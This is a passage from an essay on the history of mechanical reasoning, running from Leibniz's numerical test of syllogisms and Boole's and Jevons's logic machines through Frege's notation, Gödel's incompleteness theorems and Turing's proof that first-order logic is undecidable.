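- All A are M: 2 divides 10 and 3 divides 3, so this is true.
- All B are M: 2 divides 2 and 3 divides 21, so this is true.
- All A are B: 2 divides 10, but 21 does not divide 3, so this is false.

A single failed division refutes a syllogistic form. This is an advance on Aristotle, who needed facts about horses and stones to reject a pair of premises. Leibniz had remarked in 1666 that such examples convince people by their content and not by their form, and his new scheme let him use numbers instead.

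Aristotle's refutation of "All B are A; no C are B" translates easily into these numbers. With 2 still standing for "animal" and 3 for "rational", animal is (2, 1), man (6, 1), horse (2, 3) and stone (1, 2). A horse is then an animal that is not rational, and a stone is something that is not an animal. All men are animals, because 2 divides 6 and 1 divides 1. No horses are men, because 6 and 3 have the common factor 3, and no stones are men, because 6 and 2 have the common factor 2. But all horses are animals, because 2 divides 2 and 1 divides 3, and no stones are animals, because the first number of animal and the second number of stone are both 2. As in Aristotle's version, these opposite results rule out every conclusion with C as its subject.

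The refutation still relies on facts, but they are facts about division, which a clerk or a machine could check without knowing anything about horses. Leibniz had designed a calculator that could divide, which, as Fleckenstein notes, Blaise Pascal's earlier one could not.

### Valid by virtue of form

In another text, Leibniz gives a general test for whether an argument holds "by virtue of its form". The argument is valid if no numbers make its premises true and its conclusion false. This is very close to the modern definition of validity. Because the test covers every possible assignment of numbers, its result does not depend on the argument's subject matter.

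Trying numbers could not prove a form valid, though, because there are infinitely many pairs. A short general argument about division proves Barbara valid, but someone has to think of such an argument for each valid form. It was also unclear whether the arithmetic was strict enough to give every invalid form a counterexample.

Łukasiewicz showed in 1951 that Leibniz's arithmetical scheme accepts exactly the syllogisms that logicians commonly regard as valid. Glashoff credits the harder half of the proof, that the scheme accepts no others, to Łukasiewicz's pupil Jerzy Słupecki. The result restored the scheme's reputation. Couturat, who had published the manuscripts in 1903, believed that Leibniz's logic had largely failed, and as late as 1962 a standard history held that Leibniz never produced a calculus that covered even the whole of the syllogistic.

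Weiss was dissatisfied with the version of the syllogistic that Łukasiewicz and Słupecki had used, and redid the proof with rules for arguments, starting from Barbara and Celarent. Weiss also found that Leibniz's arithmetic needs only four numbers: 1, 2, 3 and 6. These form only nine pairs without a common factor, so there are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 ways to assign pairs to three terms. Weiss wrote a short Python program that tried these assignments on all 256 forms of syllogism. It found a counterexample to every form except the traditional 24, and an ordinary proof shows that those 24 have no counterexample in any numbers. Weiss concedes that the brute-force search may be a little lazy, but thinks it is in the spirit of Leibniz's "Let us calculate!"

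Weiss's result turns Leibniz's test into a decision procedure that takes at most 729 tries. The traditional list of 24 valid schemes could already serve as a decision procedure, but students had to take it on trust. Leibniz's arithmetic supplies a counterexample for every scheme not on the list.

Fewer than four numbers are not enough, as the invalid argument "No B are A; no C are B; so some C are A" shows. (No stones are men and no horses are stones, but no horses are men either.) With four numbers, the assignment A = (1, 2), B = (2, 3) and C = (6, 1) makes both premises true and the conclusion false. Weiss considers only sets that contain the greatest common divisor and the least common multiple of any two of their members. If such a set has three members or fewer, it is a chain like 1, 2, 4, in which one of any two numbers always divides the other. In a chain that includes 1, two numbers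 have no common factor only if one of them is 1, so every term has a 1 in either first or second place. "No B are A" can then be true only if A and B have their larger numbers in opposite places. "No C are B" requires the same of B and C, so C and A have their larger numbers in the same place. Two such terms never conflict, so "Some C are A" is true whenever the premises are, and no assignment can refute the argument.

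The chain 1, 2, 4, 8 fails for the same reason, even though it has four members. The set 1, 2, 3, 6 works because neither 2 nor 3 divides the other, so a concept can include one feature and exclude another.

### The missing numbers

Any suitable numbers will do for checking the form of an argument, but the universal notation required the *true* number of every concept. With the true numbers for gold and metal, one could find out by division whether all gold is metal. In the manuscripts of April 1679, Leibniz only checks forms, but he had not given up on the universal notation. Weiss finds passages in which Leibniz seems to think that people could obtain the true numbers, though with great difficulty.

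Finding a concept's true number requires analysing the concept completely into simple ones and giving each of those a prime. Descartes had seen the problem in a 1629 letter, where he wrote that a universal language of this kind "depends on the true philosophy". Couturat (2012) reports in *The Universal Language* that Leibniz later wrote a reply on his own copy of the letter. Leibniz agreed that the language depends on the true philosophy, but said that it does not depend on that philosophy being complete and can improve along with the sciences.

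This defence is fair for a vocabulary but weak for a method of ending disputes. Suppose the number for gold included a factor for "heaviest metal", an acceptable definition in Leibniz's time. Until platinum was found to be denser, everyone who calculated with that number would have agreed on a falsehood, and afterwards somebody would have had to correct every number built from it. Philosophical disputes are harder still, because two people who disagree about whether animals have souls will also disagree about the number for "animal". They can't start calculating until they have settled the question the calculation was meant to answer.

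Leibniz did not even have a general method for finding numbers that fit a given set of sentences. Glashoff poses this as an open problem and gives an example with four sentences about four terms, which is larger than anything in the manuscripts but small enough to solve by trial and error. A general method would still only produce numbers that agree with the sentences already accepted, which need not be the true numbers.

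Negative terms were a more technical obstacle. The natural way to write "non-man" is to swap the two numbers, so that man (6, 1) becomes non-man (1, 6) and animal (2, 1) becomes non-animal (1, 2). All men are animals, so all non-animals should be non-men. But this would require 6 to divide 2, which it does not. The swap fails because (1, 6) describes something that is neither an animal nor rational, whereas a horse is a non-man despite being an animal. Leibniz was struggling with this in the last of the nine manuscripts. Glashoff suspects it may be why Leibniz stopped there, but says nobody knows. Later logicians found ways to handle negative terms, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

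According to Umberto Eco's *The Search for the Perfect Language* (1995), Leibniz came to doubt that anyone could draw up an exact and final alphabet of concepts, and saw the real strength of the calculus in its rules of combination. The rules worked, but the alphabet would have had to contain most of what people know. AI researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to encode large stores of everyday knowledge. Glashoff calls Leibniz's scheme the direct predecessor of Gödel's method of coding logic in numbers, but Gödel avoided this difficulty because his numbers stand for written signs. They can be worked out from a formula's spelling without analysing any concepts.

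These manuscripts lay unpublished in the library at Hanover until Couturat's edition of 1903, so nineteenth-century logicians could not have learned from them. Gödel, who worked later, knew Leibniz's logical work well.

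## Boole's algebra and Jevons's logical machine

George Boole came to his algebra of logic through differential equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Boole* describes his early success with a method that treats an operation as if it were a number. For example, if D stands for the operation d/dx, the left side of the equation d²y/dx² − dy/dx − 2y = cos x becomes (D² − D − 2)y. This factorises into (D − 2)(D + 1)y, as it would if D were a number, because D obeys the laws of algebra that factorising relies on.

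Boole concluded that a calculation is correct because of the laws its signs obey, whatever the signs stand for. He applied this idea to logic in a short book in 1847 and a longer one in 1854, *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought*.

### Letters for classes

In Boole's algebra, a letter stands for a class of things. If x is the class of white things and y is the class of sheep, then xy is their overlap, the white sheep. The number 1 stands for everything under discussion, 0 for nothing, and 1 − x for everything not in x.

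Most of the laws are familiar. White sheep are the same things as sheep that are white, so xy = yx. The exception is xx = x, because things that are white and white are just the white things. (With Leibniz's numbers, repeating "animal" would turn 2 into 4.) Among ordinary numbers, only 0 and 1 satisfy this law, so Boole could treat logic as an algebra in which every letter has one of two values. The law also implies that x − xx = 0, or x(1 − x) = 0, which means that nothing both has a property and lacks it.

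Boole could write "All x are y" as x = xy, because picking out the y's from among the x's leaves all the x's. The syllogism Barbara can then be proved in a few lines of algebra.

1. x = xy (all x are y)
2. y = yz (all y are z)
3. x = x(yz) (from line 1, with yz in place of y)
4. x = (xy)z (regrouping)
5. x = xz (from line 4, with x in place of xy)

Line 5 means that all x are z. Aristotle had to accept Barbara as evident from the meaning of "all". Boole proved it, but his proof still depends on that meaning, which is the reason for writing "all x are y" as x = xy.

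### Steps that mean nothing

Every line of that proof describes a class, but Boole's general method also uses lines that do not. Suppose that men are the rational animals, so that m = ra, and we want to describe rational things in terms of men and animals. Ordinary algebra gives r = m/a, though no class is "men divided by animals". Boole used the expression anyway. He sorted everything into four groups, according to whether they are men and whether they are animals, and worked out m/a for each group, replacing each letter with 1 if the group belongs to that class and 0 if it does not.

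| Group | m/a | Boole's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Men that are animals | 1/1 = 1 | All of them are rational |
| Men that are not animals | 1/0 | There are none |
| Animals that are not men | 0/1 = 0 | None of them are rational |
| Neither men nor animals | 0/0 | All, some or none of them are rational |

So the rational things are the men, perhaps together with some things that are neither men nor animals, such as angels. This answer is correct, although the method involves dividing by zero.

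Boole thought that only the premises and the final result need an interpretation, as long as every step in between obeys the laws. He compared his fractions to the square root of −1, which mathematicians used in the middle of calculations about angles even though it measured nothing. This goes further than formalisation, which ignores the meaning of signs, because the signs in the middle of Boole's calculations have no meaning. His comparison makes the method worth trying, but it does not prove that a calculation passing through 0/0 will always end in a true result.

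William Stanley Jevons, now better known as an economist, admired Boole's results but not his methods, which he called "mystical and abstruse" in *The Substitution of Similars* (Jevons, 1869). He thought that reaching a result through unintelligible symbols did not demonstrate it, even if it was true. He therefore dropped subtraction and division, and with them the strange fractions, as Heath (1967) explains in *Modern Logic*. He also changed the meaning of the plus sign. Boole had used it only to join classes with no members in common, so A + A came to 2A, which is not a class. Jevons read it as "or", allowing overlap, so that A + A = A. This law rules out ordinary subtraction, because subtracting A from both sides would leave A = 0.

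Boole seems to have taken the complaint seriously. In what may be his last manuscript on logic, probably written while he was corresponding with Jevons, he reworked the method of his 1854 book so that every intermediate step has an interpretation, and he largely succeeded. According to Heath, the Cambridge logician John Venn resisted Jevons's simplifications and looked for a logical meaning in Boole's operations.

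A machine can carry out meaningless steps as well as meaningful ones, but Jevons's insistence on meaning helped him get a machine built. He removed everything he could not interpret from Boole's algebra, which left a procedure simple enough to carry out with levers.

### Crossing out combinations

Jevons wrote a capital letter for having a property and a small letter for lacking it, so Ab describes something that is A but not B. His method starts with every possible combination and crosses out those the premises exclude. Here is the method applied to the premises "All A are B" and "All B are C".

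| Combination | Result |
|---|---|
| ABC | Stays |
| ABc | Goes, as a B that is not C |
| AbC | Goes, as an A that is not B |
| Abc | Goes, as an A that is not B |
| aBC | Stays |
| aBc | Goes, as a B that is not C |
| abC | Stays |
| abc | Stays |

Four combinations are left. The only one with a capital A is ABC, so all A are C. The only one with a small c is abc, so anything that is not C is neither A nor B. A syllogism yields one conclusion, whereas this list contains everything the premises imply about the three terms.

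The method also tests validity. A conclusion follows if the premises have already excluded every combination it excludes. "All A are C" excludes ABc and Abc, both of which are already gone. The argument "All A are B; all C are B; so all A are C" is invalid, as when A is cats, B animals and C dogs. Its premises remove AbC, Abc and abC but leave ABc, a cat that is an animal and not a dog, which is a counterexample. Aristotle used examples such as horses and stones to reject a form, and Leibniz used numbers, but Jevons only had to look at the combinations left on the list. His method is therefore a decision procedure for arguments of this kind, and it is essentially the modern method of trying every combination of true and false.

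Jevons liked a story from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, which Barrett and Connell retell in *Jevons and the Logic ‘Piano’*. A dog chasing an animal comes to a place where the path splits three ways. It sniffs at two of the paths, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing.

### The machine

Crossing out combinations by hand is tedious and error-prone. Jevons began with a slate engraved with the combinations, then made a "logical abacus", with each combination on its own slip of wood and pins that let him lift out every slip containing a given letter. He hired a clockmaker in Salford to build the machine itself, but did not trust him. In a letter that Dunning (2022) quotes in *Logical Piano Lessons*, Jevons said he had to go there almost every day to check the work. He described the machine as looking "like a large accordion or a very small piano".

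Jevons's machine has 21 keys and handles four terms, which have 16 combinations. Sixteen of the keys are for the letters A, a, B, b, C, c, D and d, with one key per letter for each side of an equation. The other five are an equals key, two keys for "or", a full stop, and a key that resets the machine. To enter "All A are B", written as A = AB, the operator presses A on the left, the equals key, A and B on the right, and the full stop. Levers inside the machine move rods that carry the combinations, and the combinations that the premise excludes disappear from the front of the box. After "All A are B" and "All B are C", eight of the 16 remain, because each of the four combinations left in the table can occur with or without D.

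Jevons gave "some" its own letter, treating it as an adjective that picks out an unspecified part of a class. "Some nebulae" became AB, with A for "some" and B for "nebulae". This let him treat Baroco, the mood that Aristotle could prove only by contradiction, like any other mood. If all D are C and AB is not C, the only combination left with both A and B is ABcd, so some nebulae are not D. But this one syllogism uses all four of the machine's terms.

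The machine also detects contradictions. If someone enters "All A are B" and "No A are B", every combination containing A disappears. Jevons took this as proof that the premises conflict, because he required every term to apply to something. A modern logician would conclude only that there are no A's.

Jevons showed his machine to the Royal Society in 1870. According to *Victorian computation*, a page from the Museum of the History of Science in Oxford, which owns the machine, Jevons thought it "quite as likely to be laughed at as admired", and people did laugh. But the Society's referee, Thomas Archer Hirst, recommended the paper for publication and said in his report that Jevons had written it very clearly.

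### Doubling with every term

Each new term doubles the number of combinations, so six terms have 64 and ten have 1,024. Jevons once considered building a ten-term machine, but found that it would take up a whole wall of his library, as Baldwin (1901) reports in *Logical Machine*, an entry in a dictionary of philosophy. With ten letters for each combination, it would have needed 10,240 letters, and Baldwin puts the keyboard at 44 keys. (This allows for four keys besides the letters. Jevons's own machine had five.)

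In 1881 Allan Marquand, who taught logic at Princeton before he turned to art history, built a simpler machine. He arranged the combinations in a square grid, with a pointer for each, and put the letters along the edges. Baldwin says that a ten-term version would need only 124 letters and 22 keys. The 124 letters make sense if five terms run along each side of a 32 by 32 grid. The first term on each side divides it into two parts, the next into four, and so on up to 32. With one letter for each part, that takes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 letters a side, or 124 in all.

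In *Logical Machines* (1887), the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce called Marquand's machine "a vastly more clear-headed contrivance" than Jevons's. Keys pressed together on Marquand's machine mean "or", so the operator enters "All A are B" as "not A, or B" by pressing two keys at once and pulling a cord. A simple syllogism takes two such presses, compared with ten keystrokes on Jevons's machine.

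Marquand reduced the number of keys and labels, but his ten-term machine would still have needed 1,024 pointers, because the method gives every combination its own place. Electricity later made larger machines practical. Aspray's *Logic Machines* describes a twelve-term machine that two Harvard undergraduates built in 1947, which worked much like Jevons's.

### Whether the machine reasoned

In 1869 Jevons announced "a machine capable of reasoning". His 1870 paper began with Charles Babbage's calculating engines, which he took to show that mind could create "its own rival in the wheels and levers" of a machine (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *William Stanley Jevons as polymath*, 2026). He admitted that his own machine had little practical use, since people seldom need to solve complicated logical problems, and recommended it mainly for teaching. He also thought it proved that Boole's results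 were correct and that Aristotle's logic was incomplete.

Jevons's machine shows that nobody needs to understand the premises while combinations are being crossed out. It is weak evidence for the correctness of any logic, because a machine could apply Prior's rules for "tonk", which allow any statement to be derived from any other, just as reliably. The reasoning about combinations shows that Jevons's method is correct, and that reasoning is equally convincing on a slate.

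Venn thought Jevons's machine left people with most of the work. He divided logical work into four steps, which Bullock lists in *Charles Babbage and the Emergence of Automated Reason*: stating the facts in accurate logical language, putting the statements into a form an engine can use, combining them, and interpreting the result. Venn held that an engine could help only with the third step. Jevons conceded that a person has to work out what the sentences mean, enter them correctly, and gather the conclusion from the combinations left on the front of the machine.

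Reading a conclusion from the machine's output is difficult. As Aspray notes, the philosopher Francis Bradley pointed out that the machine leaves only a set of combinations, not a conclusion in the form of a proposition. Peirce thought that finding "All D is B" among the columns was much harder than drawing the conclusion without the machine. Jevons tried to find a method for turning the remaining combinations back into a short statement, but failed.

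Even so, combining premises can be difficult for people too, as one of Venn's problems illustrates. The members of a board are all either bondholders or shareholders, but not both, and all the bondholders are on the board. It follows that no shareholder is a bondholder. Anyone who was both would have to be either on the board, which the first premise rules out, or off it, which the second rules out. When about 150 students met this as a problem in ordinary logic, at most five or six solved it. In a small class that had attended a few lectures on symbolic methods, half or more did. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the results suggest that the third step isn't trivial. In the undated manuscript *Reasoning and Instinct*, Peirce remembers seeing Marquand's machine solve the same problem.

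A deeper version of the objection is that the machine relied on people for knowledge. Jevons described all inference as replacing a term with another that stands for the same thing, such as "London" with "the capital of England". His machine could make the replacement once someone had entered the equation. But deciding which terms stand for the same thing was hard to mechanise, as Bullock explains, and Jevons came to see that ability as an inexplicable gift. Leibniz's calculus had needed the same kind of knowledge in the form of the true numbers.

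### Peirce on what machines lack

Peirce gave the machines more credit than Venn did. He thought they worked on the simple principle that a machine can reason about a relation between things only if its parts can stand in that same relation. For example, a machine's parts might be connected so that whenever event A happens, event B must happen too. If B is connected to C in the same way, then A is also connected to C, although nobody made that connection separately.

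According to Peirce, people who reason do "substantially the same thing" as a reasoning machine: they construct an image that meets certain conditions and observe the result. On this account every machine is a reasoning machine, and so is a chemist's apparatus, because its parts also have relations that nobody expressly arranged. This definition makes the step from marks to inference easy, but it is so broad that calling something a reasoning machine is no longer much of a claim about intelligence.

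Boole presented his algebra as the laws by which the mind reasons. *Logical machines* (Amini, 2008) discusses how Peirce used logical machines to argue against psychologism, the view that logic is a branch of psychology. If a device with no mind can draw valid inferences, their validity hardly depends on how minds work. The success of Boole's algebra on a machine is therefore poor evidence that human thought consists of Boolean algebra.

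Still, Peirce found two "inherent impotencies" in every machine. One is a lack of initiative, because a machine cannot find its own problems or choose between possible procedures. His example was a theorem about ten straight lines in a plane. The proof needs only a few premises and very simple inferences, but it takes 70 or 80 steps, and he asked how a machine could find its way through them. Even if one did, he wrote, it would still do only the kind of thing its designer had planned. He did not regard this as a defect, because people want a machine to do their business, not its own.

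The economist Alfred Marshall had already imagined a remedy in a manuscript from about the late 1860s, which Bullock describes. He proposed a logical machine that could make slightly varied copies of itself. The copies best suited to their surroundings would last longest, so natural selection would improve the machines without anyone planning each change. Marshall never built the machine, and Peirce's question about how to find a long proof remained open.

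Peirce also complained that a machine's capacity has an absolute limit. Jevons's machine could handle only four letters, but a person with a pencil and plenty of paper can keep going. Peirce thought algebra owes much of this power to the parenthesis, which lets a reasoner treat a long expression as a single unit and build further expressions from it. The complaint was fair to the machines of Jevons and Marquand, which had a fixed place for every combination. It does not apply to all machines, since Turing's has an unlimited tape to write on.

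Peirce also saw that the machines covered only a small part of logic. They could handle "all A are B", but not arguments that depend on relations such as "is greater than". He did not expect a machine for relations to be very hard to build. But the same premises about relations can be combined in so many ways that he compared the first such machine to a hand loom, which still needs a weaver to choose the shuttles. Amini reads this as anticipating a result from the 1930s, that the full logic of relations has no decision procedure.

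In his undated manuscript, Peirce set a stricter standard for reasoning. He thought logic had advanced so far that building a machine to grind out all the known theorems of arithmetic was "a mere question of expense", but he would not, strictly speaking, have called it a reasoning machine. In his view, someone who reasons is always ready to re-examine the method and improve it. A machine that works on a fixed principle gives no assurance that the principle is right, so a person has to supply that assurance by criticising the machine. It would count as reasoning only if its design made it correct its own defects.

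By that standard, much of what people do is not reasoning either. Peirce gives the example of someone who applies a rule of arithmetic without having learned the reason for it. If the rule does not fit the case, that person goes "hopelessly astray", just as a machine would.

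## From Frege's notation to Turing's machine

Peirce knew that the logical machines of his day could not handle relations. Augustus De Morgan, a friend of Boole's, had shown how simple an inference could defeat the syllogistic for the same reason. A common version of his example is about horses:

- Every horse is an animal. So every head of a horse is the head of an animal.

This is obviously valid, but Aristotle's four statement types cannot show why. In them, "head of a horse" is one term and "head of an animal" is another, so the argument has the form "All A are B; so all C are D", which is invalid. One could add the premise "If every horse is an animal, then every head of a horse is the head of an animal", but similar arguments about tails or owners would each need their own added premise.

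### Quantifiers and relations

Frege solved the problem in 1879 with a new notation called *Begriffsschrift*, or "concept script". It gives a relation such as "is the head of" its own sign, with places for two things. It also expresses "every" and "some" with *quantifiers*, signs each with a letter that marks the places they govern. Frege drew his formulas as branching lines. In the notation that later replaced his, ∀x means "for every x", ∃x means "there is at least one x", → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and".

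- Premise: ∀x (Horse(x) → Animal(x))
- Conclusion: ∀y (∃x (Horse(x) ∧ Head(y, x)) → ∃x (Animal(x) ∧ Head(y, x)))

"Horse" now occurs as a separate part of "head of a horse", so the premise can get a grip on it. In a modern layout, the proof goes like this:

1. Every horse is an animal. (premise)
2. Suppose that h is the head of some horse.
3. Call that horse b. Then b is a horse, and h is the head of b.
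4. b is an animal. (from lines 1 and 3)
5. b is an animal, and h is the head of b. (from lines 3 and 4)
6. So h is the head of some animal.
7. Since h could be any head of a horse, every head of a horse is the head of an animal.

The same steps work for tails and owners, with no extra premises.

Quantifiers can also be nested, and their order matters. MacFarlane gives the example of "Julie is a girl who loves every boy", which implies "Every boy is loved by some girl". The reverse does not follow, because a different girl may love each boy. In symbols, one statement begins with ∃x∀y and the other with ∀y∃x. A syllogistic statement has only one "all" or "some", so it cannot express the difference.

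Frege developed his notation to show that arithmetic is part of logic, which Kant had denied. A proof could settle the matter only if no assumption from outside logic had slipped in unnoticed, so Frege wanted every premise written down and every step justified by one of a few stated rules. Aristotle had also required arguments to state all their premises, but he left it to the reader to judge what a sentence meant. With Frege's notation, a reader can check each step by comparing signs, so Frege's logic is formalised as well as schematic.

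### Signs that still mean something

Frege meant his logical formulas to express thoughts more exactly than German did, and he attacked at length the view that logic is a game with meaningless signs. In the second volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1903), he criticised mathematicians who took arithmetic to be about the signs themselves, among them Johannes Thomae, who had compared it to chess. Frege replied that a chess position does not express a thought, so nothing follows from it and nobody can apply it to anything. People can use arithmetic to measure fields because its sentences are true or false. Frege's rules ignore meaning to keep out hidden assumptions, but he accepted them because they lead from truths to truths.

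The same strictness exposed a fault in Frege's system. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege that the system's axioms led to a contradiction. They allowed a class of all classes that are not members of themselves, and this class is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Every step of the derivation follows Frege's rules. Writing proofs without gaps had made it possible to trace the contradiction to a single axiom.

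Alfred North Whitehead and Russell tried to avoid such contradictions in *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), which derives large parts of mathematics from explicit logical principles. Newell and Simon later chose theorems from the book for their program to prove.

### Hilbert makes proofs the subject

The German mathematician David Hilbert wanted a guarantee that no contradiction would turn up again. His approach grew out of an older idea about axioms. In letters to Frege from around 1900, quoted in Raguní's *Consequences of a Gödel's misjudgment* (2015), Hilbert wrote that the "points" of his geometry could be anything, such as the system "love, law, chimney-sweep". If the axioms held of these things, so would Pythagoras's theorem. Richard Dedekind had tested his theory of the real numbers in a similar way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*,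 by replacing all the technical terms with newly invented words and checking that the structure did not collapse.

These are tests of whether a theory is schematic. The words "point" and "line" become blanks, but the proofs can remain in ordinary German and rely on a reader who understands it. In the 1920s Hilbert went further and treated the proofs themselves as finite arrangements of signs. One can then ask whether any arrangement that obeys the rules ends in a contradiction such as "0 = 1", without considering what the signs mean. One can prove consistency by finding a property that all the starting formulas have and that every rule preserves, then showing that "0 = 1" lacks it.

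Hilbert and Paul Bernays managed this in 1922 for a weak system of arithmetic without quantifiers. *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (Sieg, 2020) describes how they rearranged each proof into a tree and replaced its variables with numerals. Every line then became a numerical statement that they could check by calculation. All of these statements were true, so no proof could end in a contradiction. But this system contained only reasoning that Hilbert already considered safe, and the systems that needed a consistency proof were the ones with quantifiers.

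Hilbert meant his consistency proofs to be ordinary, meaningful reasoning about finite objects, not a game with meaningless signs. He thought nobody could doubt reasoning of this kind. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, notes that Hilbert aimed to make formal proofs objects of mathematical investigation, and that a proof can become more explicit without becoming more illuminating.

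### What Gödel proved in 1931

In 1931, Gödel began *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* by observing that mathematicians had formalised large parts of their subject, so that they could carry out proofs by "a few mechanical rules". He showed that these rules cannot settle every question that the formal systems can express, although it had been natural to guess that they could.

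Logicians use "complete" in two senses. In 1929 Gödel proved that the standard rules of first-order logic are complete, meaning that every valid inference has a derivation. (*First-order logic* is the part of modern logic in which quantifiers range over individual things, such as horses or numbers, and not over properties.) His 1931 result is about theories of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines such a theory as complete if, for every statement in its language, one can derive either the statement or its negation.

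Gödel turned formulas into numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* stresses that the coding has to be purely mechanical. For example, if 1 stands for the sign "0" and 2 for the sign "=", and these numbers are used as the exponents of successive primes, the formula "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 gives the exponents 1, 2, 1, from which one can recover the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number too. The claim that a list of formulas proves a particular formula then becomes a statement about two numbers, which one can check by arithmetic.

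Gödel used this to construct a sentence G of arithmetic that is true if and only if no number codes a proof of G. Suppose the theory is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation.

- If G had a proof, that proof would have a number. The theory could verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of G, which would amount to deriving "not G". The theory would then be inconsistent. So G has no proof.
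- Since G has no proof, G is true, and "not G" is false. A theory that yields only truths therefore has no proof of "not G" either.

In 1936 Barkley Rosser changed Gödel's sentence G so that the argument requires only that the theory be consistent. Adding G as an axiom does not make the theory complete, because the enlarged theory has a new undecidable sentence of the same kind.

Gödel's second theorem follows from the first. The theory itself can prove that if it is consistent, G has no proof. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent theory cannot do. Hilbert had hoped to prove strong theories consistent by weak methods, but a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency even with all its methods. Gödel at first thought Hilbert's plan might still be possible. According to Sieg, he suggested in 1931 that some of Hilbert's safe reasoning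 might lie outside even *Principia*, but by late 1933 he thought all of it fitted within elementary number theory.

Formal systems remained useful despite Gödel's theorems. *Mathematics and language* (2015) points out that the systems Gödel named can formalise the vast majority of ordinary mathematical reasoning, as he already took for granted in 1931.

### Turing's machine, move by move

Gödel's theorems left another of Hilbert's questions open. In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a decision procedure for first-order logic, a problem known as the *Entscheidungsproblem*. A single working procedure would have solved it, but proving that none existed required a precise definition of "procedure", because the proof had to cover every possible one.

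In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) defined the computable numbers in terms of a machine with a tape and a finite number of states. His first example has four states and starts on a blank tape.

| State | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prints 0 and moves right | 2 |
| 2 | Moves right | 3 |
| 3 | Prints 1 and moves right | 4 |
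| 4 | Moves right | 1 |

After four moves the tape has a 0, a blank, a 1 and another blank. The machine is back in state 1 on the fifth square, so it repeats these moves forever. It prints 010101…, which is one third in binary with a point in front. The blank squares are for rough notes, which this machine does not need but Turing's second example does. The second machine prints 001011011101111…, with one more 1 in each block. It uses an "x" to keep its place, and its next move depends on whether it finds an "x", a figure or a blank.

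Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating on paper. He argued that the person can use only a finite number of symbols, since with infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. The person can also take in only a limited number of symbols at once. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. For similar reasons, only a finite number of states of mind matter. If "state of mind" seems too vague, a written note can replace it. The person takes one step, writes down how to continue, and leaves. The next step then depends only on the note and the symbols on the paper, so a machine can take it.

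Turing admitted that arguments like these appeal to intuition and are "rather unsatisfactory mathematically", but they persuaded Gödel. A few months before Turing's paper appeared, Alonzo Church had published his own definition, in terms of a calculus of functions, and used it to give a negative answer to Hilbert's question. Gödel had called that definition "thoroughly unsatisfactory" when Church first proposed it to him, according to a letter by Church that Sieg quotes. Turing showed in an appendix that the two definitions pick out the same calculations, but only his came with an account of what a person calculating can do.

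### Why no machine can decide first-order logic

A machine's table is a finite piece of text, so Turing could encode it as a number, much as Gödel had done with formulas. He also described a *universal machine*, which reads the table of any other machine from its tape and then does what that machine would do. Machines can therefore work on descriptions of machines, and his proof depends on this.

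Turing called a machine *circle-free* if it prints 0s and 1s forever, and *circular* if it prints only a finite number of them. Suppose a tester could determine from any machine's number whether that machine is circle-free. Then one could build a machine H that includes the tester and goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. When H finds the number of the first circle-free machine, it computes and prints that machine's first figure. For the second circle-free machine it prints the second figure, and so on. The tester always gives a result and a circle-free machine always produces the figure H needs, so H never gets stuck and is itself circle-free.

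But H has a number too, and eventually reaches it. Suppose H is the hundredth circle-free machine on the list. It must now print its own hundredth figure, and its instructions are to find that figure by running H until H prints its hundredth figure. It can work out the first 99, but the hundredth leads it back to the same instruction. H therefore never prints another figure, which makes it circular after all. This contradiction shows that no such tester exists.

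There is also no machine that can determine, for every machine M, whether M ever prints a 0. If there were, it could also test altered versions of M in which another mark replaces the first 0, the first two 0s, and so on. A second machine could run these tests in turn and print a 0 if it found a version that never prints one. This second machine would never print a 0 exactly when M prints infinitely many 0s, so testing it would show whether M does. The same procedure for 1s would then show whether M prints infinitely many 0s or 1s, which is what it means to be circle-free, and no machine can determine that for every M.

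Turing then connected machines to logic by writing, for any machine M, a first-order formula meaning that if the tape starts blank and M follows its table, then at some stage a 0 appears on some square. The first line of the table above would become roughly this: for every stage x and square y, if the machine is in state 1 and scanning the blank square y at stage x, then at the next stage there is a 0 on y, the machine is in state 2 and scanning the square to the right, and all other squares are unchanged.

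- If M does print a 0, the formula has a proof, because one can follow M's moves one at a time and derive each new stage from the last.
- If the formula has a proof, it is true when one reads it as a description of M, so M does print a 0.

A method for deciding which formulas of first-order logic have proofs would also determine which machines ever print a 0. No machine can determine this, so no machine can decide first-order logic.

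Turing noted that his result, that no general method can tell whether a formula is provable, is "quite different" from Gödel's. Gödel found statements that a particular theory can neither prove nor refute. Without such statements, a machine could have decided whether any given statement was provable by listing proofs until it reached a proof of the statement or of its negation.

### Checking, listing and deciding

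Checking a proof is mechanical. A checker confirms that each formula in a finite list is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Gaifman (2000), in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, calls this the "non-negotiable requirement" on a deductive system. In 1931 a person did the checking, as *A Simple Character String Proof of the "True but Unprovable" Version* (2014) notes, but had to be able to do it without any intuition about what the formulas meant.

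A machine can also list everything that has a proof. In his 1939 course at Notre Dame, published as *Logic Lectures* (2017), Gödel imagined a machine with a crank that would write down one logical truth at each turn and eventually all of them. He said it "would really replace thinking completely" for deriving formulas. In the rest of the passage, quoted in *On mind & Turing's machines* (Sieg, 2006), Gödel describes a better machine for simpler logics, which looks like a typewriter and rings a bell if the typed formula is a logical truth. One could build it for the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and also for quantifiers with one-place predicates, such as "is a horse", but not for the whole of first-order logic.

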